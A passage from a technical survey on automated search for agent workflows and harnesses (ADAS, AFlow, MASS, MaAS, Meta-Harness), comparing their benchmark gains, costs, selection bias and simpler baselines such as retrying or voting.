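Program code can express any computation, including loops and conditions. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used it as the search space in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (a later paper by Madžar and Mekterović has the same title). The proposer gets a framework of under 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. To create an agent, it writes one function that takes in a task and returns an answer.

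The search keeps an archive of every agent so far and its score, starting with five well-known hand-built designs. These include one in which the model reasons step by step, one in which it criticizes and revises its own answer, and one in which several agents debate. In each round, the proposer reads the archive, describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent and writes the code. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is novel. If the code crashes during testing, the proposer can revise it up to five times. The agent then joins the archive even if it scored badly.

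Keeping weak agents helped in a test on ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. GPT-4 wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them, for 25 rounds. In round 3, GPT-4 wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs reused this pattern. The winning agent added an elaborate feedback step built from ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, though none of these ideas scored well at first.

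On other benchmarks, Hu and colleagues report gains of 13.6 points over the hand-built designs on DROP, a reading test, and 14.4 points on MGSM, a set of math problems. Researchers who compared ADAS with their own methods have had mixed results. In *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), ADAS's agents averaged 67.2% on six benchmarks, while the same model answering directly in a single call averaged 72.8%.

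The best agent that ADAS found for HotpotQA in that comparison makes 14 model calls. Three "experts" answer the question, and two rounds of retrieval, verification and refinement follow. The "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" is instructed to retrieve relevant information from a knowledge base, but the printed code gives it neither a knowledge base nor a search tool, so the model has to answer from memory. Scoring only the final answers does not reveal this.

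Zhang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the archive. The proposer receives all the earlier programs at once, distinguished only by their order and scores, and useful lessons become harder to pick out as the archive grows.

### AFlow's tree of workflows

AFlow also writes workflows as code, but it stores past attempts in a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turned one workflow into another. The experiments keep the model, its randomness setting and the output formats fixed, so the search can change only the prompts and the code that connects the model calls.

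The proposer also gets a set of *operators*, which are ready-made pieces for common jobs. *Generate* produces an answer, and *Format* puts it in the required form. *Review and Revise* criticizes an answer and rewrites it, *Ensemble* picks the most consistent of several answers, *Test* runs code against test cases and prompts for repairs, and *Programmer* writes and runs a short program. *Custom* is a plain model call for which the proposer writes the prompt. Operators save the proposer from reinventing standard techniques, but the search can work without them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the search reached 93.1% with no operators, and the proposer wrote its own version of Ensemble.

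AFlow starts its search with a nearly blank workflow that makes a single call. It sets aside 20% of the tasks for validation and runs the blank workflow on them five times. It keeps the tasks whose scores vary most between runs, since tasks that the system always or never solves are of little use for comparing designs. It then repeats four steps.

**Selection.** The software picks a workflow to edit from the best few so far and the blank one. Workflow $i$, with score $s_i$, has the probability

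$$P(i) = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of workflows to choose from and $s_{\max}$ is the best score. The first term gives every workflow an equal share and the second favors high scores. Suppose three workflows score 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, and the blank one scores 48.7%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and scores in percent, their chances are 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. The blank workflow thus always has some chance of a fresh start. (The paper's appendix swaps the two constants, which would even out the chances somewhat. Entering the scores as fractions instead of percentages would make the choice almost uniform.)

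In the expansion step, the proposer receives the chosen workflow, the edits already tried on it and their results, and logs of questions the workflow got wrong. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.

**Evaluation.** The software runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and averages the scores.

The software records the edit and its effect on the score in the parent's list. When it next selects that parent, it shows the proposer which edits helped and which did not.

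The AFlow paper describes this as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games. Those programs start at the root and work down the tree, then use each result to update every position on the path back up. AFlow instead selects directly from a short list and passes experience back only to the parent.

### One edit to the encyclopedia system

Suppose AFlow is improving the encyclopedia system. It has selected the four-step workflow, which scores 60% on the validation tasks, as the parent. The parent's list contains two earlier edits. Drafting three answers and taking a vote lowered the score to 58%, and a longer prompt for the summarizer lowered it to 59%. The log includes the Madeira question, which the system answered with the parish's population instead of the archipelago's.

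The proposer sees that voting didn't help and that the wrong answer is a figure for the wrong place. It writes a one-line description of its edit, "Add a step that names the place the question asks about," and then the new code:

```
summary = summarize(question, search(question))
place   = custom(question, summary, "Name the place whose figure the question asks for.")
query   = write_query(question, summary, place)
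answer  = extract(question, summary, search(query))
```

The second line is new, and the third now passes its result to the query writer. If the five runs average 64%, the edit goes into the parent's list as a success, and the new workflow joins the tree with an empty list. If they average 57%, the edit goes into the parent's list as a failure.

The list contains only one-line descriptions and scores, which can hide important differences between versions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues published the tree from a search on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Adding the Programmer operator to the blank workflow raised the score from 48.7% to 52.4%. The proposer then tried adding Ensemble to the improved workflow three times, with an identical description each time. The three versions scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, so the list recorded the same idea as one success and two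 failures. It gave later steps of the search no information about what the better version did differently.

The proposer also did not carry lessons from one branch to another, because each parent workflow's list contained only its own failures. On three different workflows, it added a step to generate solutions by several approaches, and the first attempt scored zero each time, presumably because the code failed to run. On one of the three, a later attempt with the same description did run, but it scored 52.1%, below its parent's 53.8%.

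Even so, the search found a workflow that scored 55.1% on validation, and AFlow solved 56.2% of the held-out MATH problems, compared with 48.6% for a direct call to the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the workflows, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ran them. They averaged 80.3% across six benchmarks of math, coding and question answering. The best hand-built method, which takes the most common of five answers, averaged 76.0%.

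Some of the improvements come from modest changes. The best workflow for HotpotQA generates three answers, picks the most consistent and shortens it to a bare name or phrase. AFlow found from its logs that the last step helps, because the scorer counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer and extra words lower the score.

A good workflow can also make a small model competitive with a larger one. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% inside AFlow's workflow, for a total of 5 cents. The larger GPT-4o scored 93.9% with direct calls, for 64 cents. The 5 cents excludes the search that produced the workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts one AFlow search of up to 20 rounds at about $44.

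### Prompts first, then topology

AFlow may change a prompt in one round and the structure in the next, so a new structure can look bad only because its prompts are poor. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, try to avoid this by searching in three stages. Their method, MASS, builds systems from a few kinds of block: parallel agents whose answers are combined by vote, agents that review and revise an answer, agents that debate, and task-specific extras such as a summarizer or a tool for running code.

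The first stage uses MIPRO to optimize the prompts in each block separately. It starts with a single agent, then optimizes the smallest working version of each block. For debate, this is two agents that answer and one that debates their answers. The software measures each block's *influence*, its validation score divided by that of the optimized single agent.

The second stage searches over topologies with the prompts fixed. For each candidate, the software keeps or drops each block at random, and more influential blocks are more likely to stay. With the setting Zhou, Wan and colleagues used, three blocks with influences of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95 would have about a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being kept, respectively. The software then chooses how many agents and rounds each remaining block gets, up to ten agents in total, and puts the blocks in a fixed order. It tests ten designs three times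 each and keeps the best. In the third stage, MIPRO optimizes all the prompts of the winning design together, since an agent may need different instructions when it works with others.

Dropping most blocks makes sense because they don't help. On HotpotQA with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, debate added about 3% to the score of an optimized single agent, and the other blocks added nothing or lowered it.

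Over eight benchmarks, a single agent with a simple step-by-step prompt averaged 65.3% and the finished MASS systems averaged 78.8%. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change | Approximate gain in points | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize the single agent's prompt | 2 to 3 | Prompts |
| Replace the single agent with the best optimized block | 6 | Prompts and number of agents |
| Combine blocks into a larger design | 3 | Topology |
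| Optimize all the prompts together | 2 | Prompts |

Zhou, Wan and colleagues stress the importance of prompts, and two of the steps, worth about 5 points together, directly support this. But the largest step compares an optimized team with an optimized single agent, so it mixes the two kinds of change. Both matter, but these results don't settle which matters more. In a separate test on MATH, a single agent with an optimized prompt was more accurate than teams that had default prompts and used at least as much text, which favors prompts when computation is limited.

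ADAS did better in this comparison than in AFlow's own comparison, averaging 69.7%. That is above the single agent but slightly below a hand-built debate, which averaged 70.3%. AFlow has no overall average because the comparison gives no result for it on two of the eight benchmarks. AFlow's instructions for the proposer worked properly only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Zhou, Wan and colleagues used that model to write its workflows and list its scores for reference only. A search method's results can depend on the proposer it was written for, as well as on its rule for choosing the next design.

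### A new workflow for each question

All the searches described so far return a single design to use on every task, although some questions, such as what the capital of France is, need far less work than others. Other methods produce a design for each question. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists two, MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow, that train a model to write a multi-agent system on demand. CaptainAgent assembles a team of agents during the task.

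*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MaAS. An *agentic supernet* is a stack of layers, four in the paper's experiments, each with the same menu of operators, such as a single call, a debate, or a loop of reasoning and tool use. The search produces a *controller*, a small neural network that picks operators from the menu for each new question, rather than a finished design.

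At each layer, the controller scores every operator based on the question and the operators it has already chosen. It then takes operators from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to more than 0.3. If the top operator scores 0.35, it runs alone, but if the top two score 0.25 and 0.20, both run. One of the operators is "stop here," so an easy question may pass through only one layer.

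During the search, the controller draws four systems for each question. The software runs them and makes the controller more likely to draw the ones that answered correctly with little text. It also uses written criticism, much as TextGrad does, to revise the operators' prompts, randomness settings and internal structure.

With GPT-4o-mini, MaAS averaged 83.6% on five math and coding benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow and 77.5% for calling the model directly. MaAS and AFlow differed more in cost. On MATH, where their scores were only half a point apart, MaAS cost $3.38 for the search and $0.42 for the test run, while AFlow cost $22.50 and $1.66.

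Removing the written criticism from MaAS lowered its accuracy on MATH from 51.8% to 48.2%. Removing the option to stop early or the penalty for cost barely changed accuracy, but the cost per question rose by about a fifth in the first case and about half in the second. On these fairly uniform benchmarks, then, fitting the design to the question seems to have mostly saved money. It appeared to matter more on GAIA, whose varied tasks call for web browsing, reading files and other skills. MaAS scored 20.7% there, compared with 16.3% for GPTSwarm and 8.0% for AFlow.

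MaAS keeps the model that carries out the design fixed. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains this model, the executor, along with the designer. For each question, the designer writes a short Python script that sets out the agents' roles, their tools and the order of their work. The executor then acts as each agent in the script. In the main experiments, the designer and executor share one set of weights.

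When such a system fails, either the design or the execution could be at fault. To separate them, the training software has the designer write four designs for each question and runs each one four times. A design's reward is its success rate over those four runs, which reduces the effect of lucky or unlucky execution. If the designs succeed in three, one, two and two of their runs, the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, then makes designs like the first more likely. The software evaluates the executor by comparing all 16 runs.

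Every agent in a run gets the same reward, so the reward provides some information for training about the whole design but none about the individual steps.

If the designer and executor trained at the same time, each would also have to adapt to the other's changes, so the software trains one role for 30 steps and then the other. Before this training, the model learns to imitate examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. On six math and coding benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, imitation alone raised the average score from 27.2% for a single agent to 32.2%, the same as MaAS. AFlow and ADAS both scored below the single agent. *MetaAgent-X* reports gains of up to 21.7% over the other methods after reinforcement learning.

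### Searching over the whole harness

By 2026, language models could work in large codebases well enough for researchers to give the proposer much more of the job. In Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, the proposer is a *coding agent*, a model that can run commands and read and edit files. Each candidate is a complete program that determines what the model under test sees at each step, including what the program stores, what it retrieves and how it builds prompts.

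Each tested harness gets its own folder, with its source code, scores and full traces. At the start of a round, the proposer looks through these folders with ordinary command-line tools, works out what seems to be going wrong, and writes one or more new harnesses. It can start from any earlier harness, combine two or begin again, whereas AFlow uses a formula to choose a parent. The software checks that the new harnesses have the right form, runs them on the search tasks and adds their folders to the collection. At the end, the search returns the harnesses on the Pareto front, usually for accuracy against the amount of text each one puts in its prompts. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

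Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) of code, scores and traces, while the earlier methods they examined gave the proposer at most about 30,000 tokens per step. No model can read 10 million tokens in one prompt, so the proposer has to choose what to read. In the search on TerminalBench-2, the benchmark of command-line problems, it typically read 82 files per round, about two-fifths of them source code and two-fifths traces.

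That search began with Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that scored 64.4%. The proposer's first two harnesses each fixed a suspected bug and also rewrote the prompt. They scored lower, at 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer attributed the drop to the new prompt, which both harnesses shared. When it restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes, the score recovered to 63.3%. The proposer's reasoning was sensible, although a difference of four or five points on 89 tasks could easily be due to chance.

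After three more failures, the proposer stopped changing how the harness worked and instead added a command that runs before the first model call. The command lists the files in the working folder, the available programming languages and the free memory, and the harness puts the results in the prompt. Models usually spend their first two to four turns finding this out. The change took about 80 lines of code and produced the best harness in the search.

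| Task | Model under test | Meta-Harness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.6% | 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-built harness |
| Olympiad-level math with a library of solved problems | Average of five models | 38.8% | 34.1% without the library, 37.5% with keyword search |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, 81.8% for ForgeCode |
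| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% | 35.5% for Goose, the next best |

The text classification result is the most convincing. The search did not use the test questions, the harness added less than a quarter as much text as ACE, and it led on nine further datasets, with 73.1% against 70.2%. On the math problems, the harness uses keywords to sort each question into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and looks up solved examples differently for each. Most of its gain comes from having a library of solved examples at all, since ordinary keyword search of the library was only 1.3 points behind. Four of the five models had no role in the search. The TerminalBench-2 scores come from the same tasks that the search used. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's higher score from its public code.

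Lee and colleagues also gave other search methods the same proposer and the same number of tests on the classification datasets. The best harness from Meta-Harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks. TTT-Discover was next best at 45.6%, and GEPA scored 40.2%. They attribute the difference mainly to the raw traces.

### What each representation allows

A proposer that can write any program can also write broken ones. In *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested ADAS and found that more than 20% of the designs it produced were invalid. Their own method rules out such errors. They split four well-known hand-built systems into components and wrote a grammar that determines which components can follow which.

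The rules depend on how many answers each component takes in and gives out. A step-by-step reasoner can produce one answer or five. A debate takes several answers, and a majority vote reduces several to one, so neither can follow a component that produces only one. One valid design is five agents in different roles, followed by two rounds of debate and a step that merges the answers. The software generates designs by choosing rules at random, gives extra turns to components it has rarely tried, and keeps the design with the best validation score. No language model writes code during the search.

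This simple procedure beat earlier automatic methods on four of five math and question-answering benchmarks, and its search used fewer resources. Singh and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways of choosing designs, including Monte Carlo tree search, but these brought no improvement. For benchmarks like these, a small set of good components may help more than a sophisticated search of a large space.

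The encyclopedia system would not fit this grammar, however. Every component must pass on complete answers, and a search query is not an answer. Each of the other representations also rules something out:

| Representation | A change it could make to the encyclopedia system | A change it could not make |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between fixed agents (GPTSwarm) | Send the first article to the answering step as well as the summarizer | Repeat the search until a population figure turns up |
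| Components joined by a grammar (Grammar Search) | Let five agents debate their answers before another merges them | Pass a search query from one component to the next |
| Blocks in a fixed order (MASS) | Draft several answers and take a vote | Review the winning answer after the vote |
| Layers of operators (MaAS) | Answer an easy question with one call and debate a hard one | Return to an earlier layer when a later one fails |
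| Code with a fixed model (AFlow) | Skip the second search if the first summary contains the answer | Use a larger model for the hardest step |
| Code for the whole agent or harness (ADAS, Meta-Harness) | Save useful articles and look them up again later in the run | Change the model's weights |

People can add components or operators to most of these, so the limits are less strict than the table suggests. But someone has to think of the addition first, except in the last two rows, where the proposer can write it.

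Hu and colleagues argue that code is also easier to debug than a network or a graph because people can read it, but that depends on how much code there is. The harnesses that Meta-Harness found run from about 100 to 1,000 lines. It took a careful reader to notice that the "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" had no source to retrieve from.

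## Do the designs found by search beat simpler uses of the same budget?

A search usually overstates how good its winner is, as in the earlier example, where the best of 20 designs averaged about 69% on 100 tasks but would solve only 60% of all tasks. The size of that error follows a simple rule. If $K$ equally good designs have scores with independent, roughly normal errors of standard deviation $e$, the highest score is too high by

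$$\kappa_K\, e \quad\text{on average, with } \kappa_4 \approx 1.03,\ \kappa_{16} \approx 1.77,\ \kappa_{20} \approx 1.87.$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With $e = 4.9$ points and 20 designs, the winner's score is about 9.2 points too high. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve this bias. With 100 tasks, if half of the error variance is luck that all the designs share, the bias is about 6.5 points instead of 9.2.

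Real designs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true success rates vary between designs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer among 20 will look about 10.7 points better than the average design but will really be only about 2.9 points better.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of selection tasks. They also tested the results on 600 held-out tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

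GEPA's validation scores had the same problem. With 16 validation tasks, they showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting benchmark where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' messages where the real gain was 1.2. (The gains in GEPA's original paper were measured on separate test tasks, so this bias does not affect them.) The inflated scores did not make the prompts worse. In longer searches, GEPA's real gain on question sorting was between 18 and 21 points whether it had 16, 64 or 256 validation tasks, probably because smaller validation sets left more runs for trying new prompts. MIPROv2 gained 11.4 points with 256 validation tasks but only 5.8 with 16.

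Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on only 64 fresh tasks removed the bias on average. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, and many of the gains reported for design search are no bigger than that.

Held-out tasks can show that a gain is real. Judging whether the search was worth running also requires comparing that gain with what a simpler method could achieve using the same computation.

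### Ignoring the earlier designs

The simplest alternative to a search that learns is one that doesn't. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou tried both in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. In one version of the search, the proposer saw all the earlier agents and their scores, as in ADAS. In another, it saw only the seven agents that the search started with, so each new design was a fresh attempt. In an evolutionary version, it saw the seven best agents so far. These are the average held-out scores over three runs of the agent that did best in each search:

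| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Proposer sees all designs | Proposer sees only starting agents | Proposer sees best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (math) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

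Searching with the full history of earlier designs worked worse than searching with no history, mostly because of MGSM. Showing only the best designs produced slightly better agents than showing none on the tasks used for the search, but this advantage disappeared on held-out tasks. So most of the improvement over the starting agents seems to have come from writing many designs and picking a good one, and little from learning from earlier designs.

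A search might still be worthwhile if its designs were good at different things, since a system could then choose among them for each question. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou compared which questions each agent answered correctly and found a lot of overlap, especially in the evolutionary version. The version that ignored the history had the highest share of questions that at least one agent got right.

They also calculated when a design pays for itself. Suppose the search costs $C_0$, the new agent costs $c_1$ per question and is right with probability $p_1$, and the old agent costs $c_0$ and is right with probability $p_0$. The cost per correct answer is the same for both after

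$$n = \frac{C_0}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1}$$

questions. If the new agent's running cost has risen by a larger factor than its accuracy, the denominator is negative and the search never pays off. The break-even point was about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, in both cases for the search that ignored earlier designs. The other combinations of benchmark and method never broke even. Cost per correct answer is a harsh standard for anyone who needs higher accuracy and is willing to pay for it, but it is a reasonable one for high-volume, low-stakes work.

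Elaborate search rules have also shown little advantage over simple ones in automated machine-learning research. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents, all running GPT-5.4, 100 steps each to improve machine-learning code. A four-stage tree search had the best average improvement on held-out tests, 0.193 on a normalized scale, but a greedy search, which keeps an edit only if the score rises, reached 0.192. An agent using a more traditional form of Monte Carlo tree search came last. Greedy search did well when many small edits helped and stalled when few did, so Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once it stops improving. This agent beat the other six.

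### Trying the task again

Instead of searching for a better harness, one can spend computation on running the existing system several times on the same task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which fixes 28 of the 89 command-line problems in the version that Meta-Harness used. Every method started from the same minimal harness, which had a single tool for running commands, and got five attempts per task. The search method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), reads failed runs and rewrites prompts, tools and control logic.

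In one setting, no method had access to the unit tests that determine whether a task has been solved, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests supplied feedback during the attempts. Average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were as follows:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 |
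| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Retrying did at least as well as searching in both settings, but the paper's headline comparison overstates the gap with tests. The headline figures are 82.0% for independent attempts and 69.7% for the revised harness. For the first figure, the tests picked out the successful attempt, while the second is an average over single attempts. When both methods get five attempts, the difference is 3 points.

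Comparing at equal budgets also favors retrying because retrying takes extra attempts on every new task, while a better harness only has to be found once. Even a small improvement could therefore justify the search if it carried over to thousands of new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether improvements carry over by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a harness on 10 more and measuring it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points, for an average change of zero. Doubling the budget did not help Opus.

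With 34 tasks and two runs of each, the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of a few points. Five rounds is also a short search compared with the about 60 harnesses that Meta-Harness typically tests. But the edits suggest a reason for the poor transfer. When the proposer revised the harness for single tasks, it often wrote down the solution to a particular problem, such as which version of a program to install and how long to wait for it. These notes save time on that task but don't help with others.

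Other held-out tests have also been discouraging. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two search methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, scored below the starting harness in half of 24 comparisons, by up to about ten points. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) compared methods with equal budgets on ALFWorld, the simulated household chores. An unmodified harness and a GEPA-style prompt search both succeeded on 64.2% of tasks, and a search over the structured harness succeeded on 65.7%. The structured search and the unmodified harness differed in outcome on only four tasks.

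Supporters of design search have mostly accepted the criticism and changed their methods. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* attributes the problem to poor testing of individual edits, whose effects can be hidden by unrelated tasks and random variation. Its method, HarnessLens, tests edits more selectively and was best or tied for best in 8 of 12 comparisons, using one twenty-fourth of Self-Harness's budget. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 software tasks and tests the result on 450 others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each round of search, so that an edit has to work on all of them, and tests the result on five others. *OmniHarness-RSI* (November 2026) also keeps its test tasks out of both the search and the choice of harness.

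### Games and weak starting points

Wang and colleagues, who found no benefit on Terminal-Bench, found a large one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for each game depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with a person. The researchers started from a strong hand-built harness called VISTA, with its memory switched off, and allowed 2,000 actions per game. They compared an agent that could only refine its strategy with one that could also revise its harness while it played.

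| Model | Fixed harness | Can revise memory | Can revise memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Both models' scores rose by about 80% with the full set of changes. The models wrote small programs, such as one that compares two successive screens, and used each about ten times on average. In one game, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. The scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's, which magnifies improvements in efficiency. On average, Opus completed 6.2 of 7.3 levels per game, up from 4.5, which is a smaller but still clear improvement.

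The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, whose five game tasks include running a theme park and exploring dungeons. Over 12 hours of play, the average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what limits performance in each setting. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most problems the model can solve at all, and the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning. The games are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback after every action, so a new tool can supply something the agent lacked.

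This is a plausible account, but the two sets of experiments differ in more than the kind of task. In the games, the agent adapted its harness to a single game while playing it, and nobody tested whether the result helped in other games. In the Terminal-Bench experiment with held-out tasks, the search had to produce a reusable design. Revising the harness separately for each Terminal-Bench task did nearly as well as retrying, so whether the design is meant for one task or for reuse may matter as much as the kind of task. The room for improvement can also disappear quickly, as VISTA reportedly achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

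Reusable designs can produce large held-out gains when the starting harness is poor. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests proposers with the same starting harnesses, models and budgets. Each proposer is a coding agent that may read traces from one set of tasks and average scores from another, but cannot reach the final test tasks, which are on a separate server. The main limit is four full passes through each of the two visible sets.

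Five models took part, each with a shared set of coding tools and with its maker's own, in 111 scored runs. The paper measures gain as the share of the possible improvement that the proposer achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}.$$

Converted back to ordinary percentages, these are the average results for the strongest and weakest proposers with the shared tools:

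| Task | Starting harness | After search by Claude Opus 5 | After search by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 34 | 76 | 43 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46 | 72 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24 | 46 | 27 |
| GAIA (varied tasks for an assistant) | 0 | 47 | 17 |

For Opus, these gains are much larger than the noise. For Terra, the changes on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench are too small to distinguish from zero. But Ursekar and colleagues deliberately started with simple, untuned harnesses that did no better than the weakest publicly available ones, and the one for GAIA didn't work at all. The results show that a good proposer can replace a lot of routine engineering, but not whether it can improve on a good engineer's work or whether repeated attempts with the original harness would have achieved as much.

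Changing the proposer's model moved $g$ by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.08 for changing its coding tools. The gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. Negative results obtained with older proposers may therefore no longer hold, including those from 2025 on whether a proposer benefits from seeing earlier designs.

The better proposers tried changes to more parts of the harness. On all four tasks, runs with lower gains used a larger share of their actions to read evaluation output, and only 7 of the 111 runs requested detailed sections of traces. Short summaries of which tasks failed may have been enough, or weaker proposers may have needed to read more. On the hidden tasks, most submitted harnesses scored below the best validation score seen during the search, which is expected because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

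### One agent instead of a team

A simple alternative to searching for a team of agents is to have a single agent answer several times and take a vote. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six automatic methods, including ADAS, AFlow and MaAS, with a vote over five answers. They used four models and hard benchmarks in math, science, software repair and web research. The vote was usually more accurate and often cost less than a tenth as much, with the cost of the search included. The exception was a set of very difficult math problems, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better.

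These benchmarks may not suit teams of agents, so Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a task that should. It gives the prices of several companies' shares over 30 days, along with the trades of several investors, and asks which investor could first have reached a certain profit. Separate agents can work on different investors at the same time. The vote still beat the automatic designs, and so did a team designed by experts, which used one agent to look up prices, another to calculate, and ordinary code to compare the investors. The searches therefore missed a better team design, but they had only 16 validation problems, which is very few for telling good designs from lucky ones.

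The automatically generated designs also tended to work like simpler ones. Agents with different titles did much the same work, and many teams amounted to several attempts followed by a vote. If a team does no more than that, the search budget has gone toward producing a design equivalent to the baseline.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports better results for search, but not for using multiple agents. When one agent played all the roles in the workflows that AFlow found, in a single conversation, the average score with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks fell only slightly, from 78.9% to 77.7%. The paper also introduces OneFlow, a search that favors fewer agents with longer prompts. Its workflows averaged 79.4% when one agent carried them out, compared with 73.1% for a vote over five answers, at about a third of the vote's estimated running cost. The vote's score on one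 math benchmark is suspiciously low, 13 points below that of a single step-by-step answer, but OneFlow leads by about 4 points even without that benchmark.

In these results, the search was useful because it found a good sequence of instructions, which a single agent could carry out. However, the experiment used older benchmarks and a small model from 2024, and most of the models that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested are much stronger. A workflow that supplies basic checks and formatting helps a weak model more than a strong one.

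Information theory also offers an argument for using one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that processing a message can't restore information missing from it, such as a fact that one agent left out of its summary for another. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that need several facts when both could use the same amount of text for reasoning. Teams may still win when the material is so long or noisy that one agent loses track of it.

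Results from hand-built teams of agents are mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, with comparable computation, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and a layered mixture of models beat voting by 2.7. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), studies often disagree because one holds fixed something that another varies, such as how much material an agent must read or how much it may think.

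In reports that favor search, the methods compared still often have unequal budgets. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used AFlow to build teams of small models that beat the larger GPT-5.4 on some logic puzzles. A team could make up to 20 model calls, while GPT-5.4 answered once.

### More reliable or more capable?

An improved average can mean two things. The system may succeed more often on tasks that it could already solve sometimes, or it may solve tasks that it never could before. If repeated attempts with the old design would solve the same tasks, the search has mainly saved some attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tried to separate the two using pass@k, the share solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If a system succeeds in $c_i$ of $n$ runs on task $i$, the estimate over $N$ tasks is

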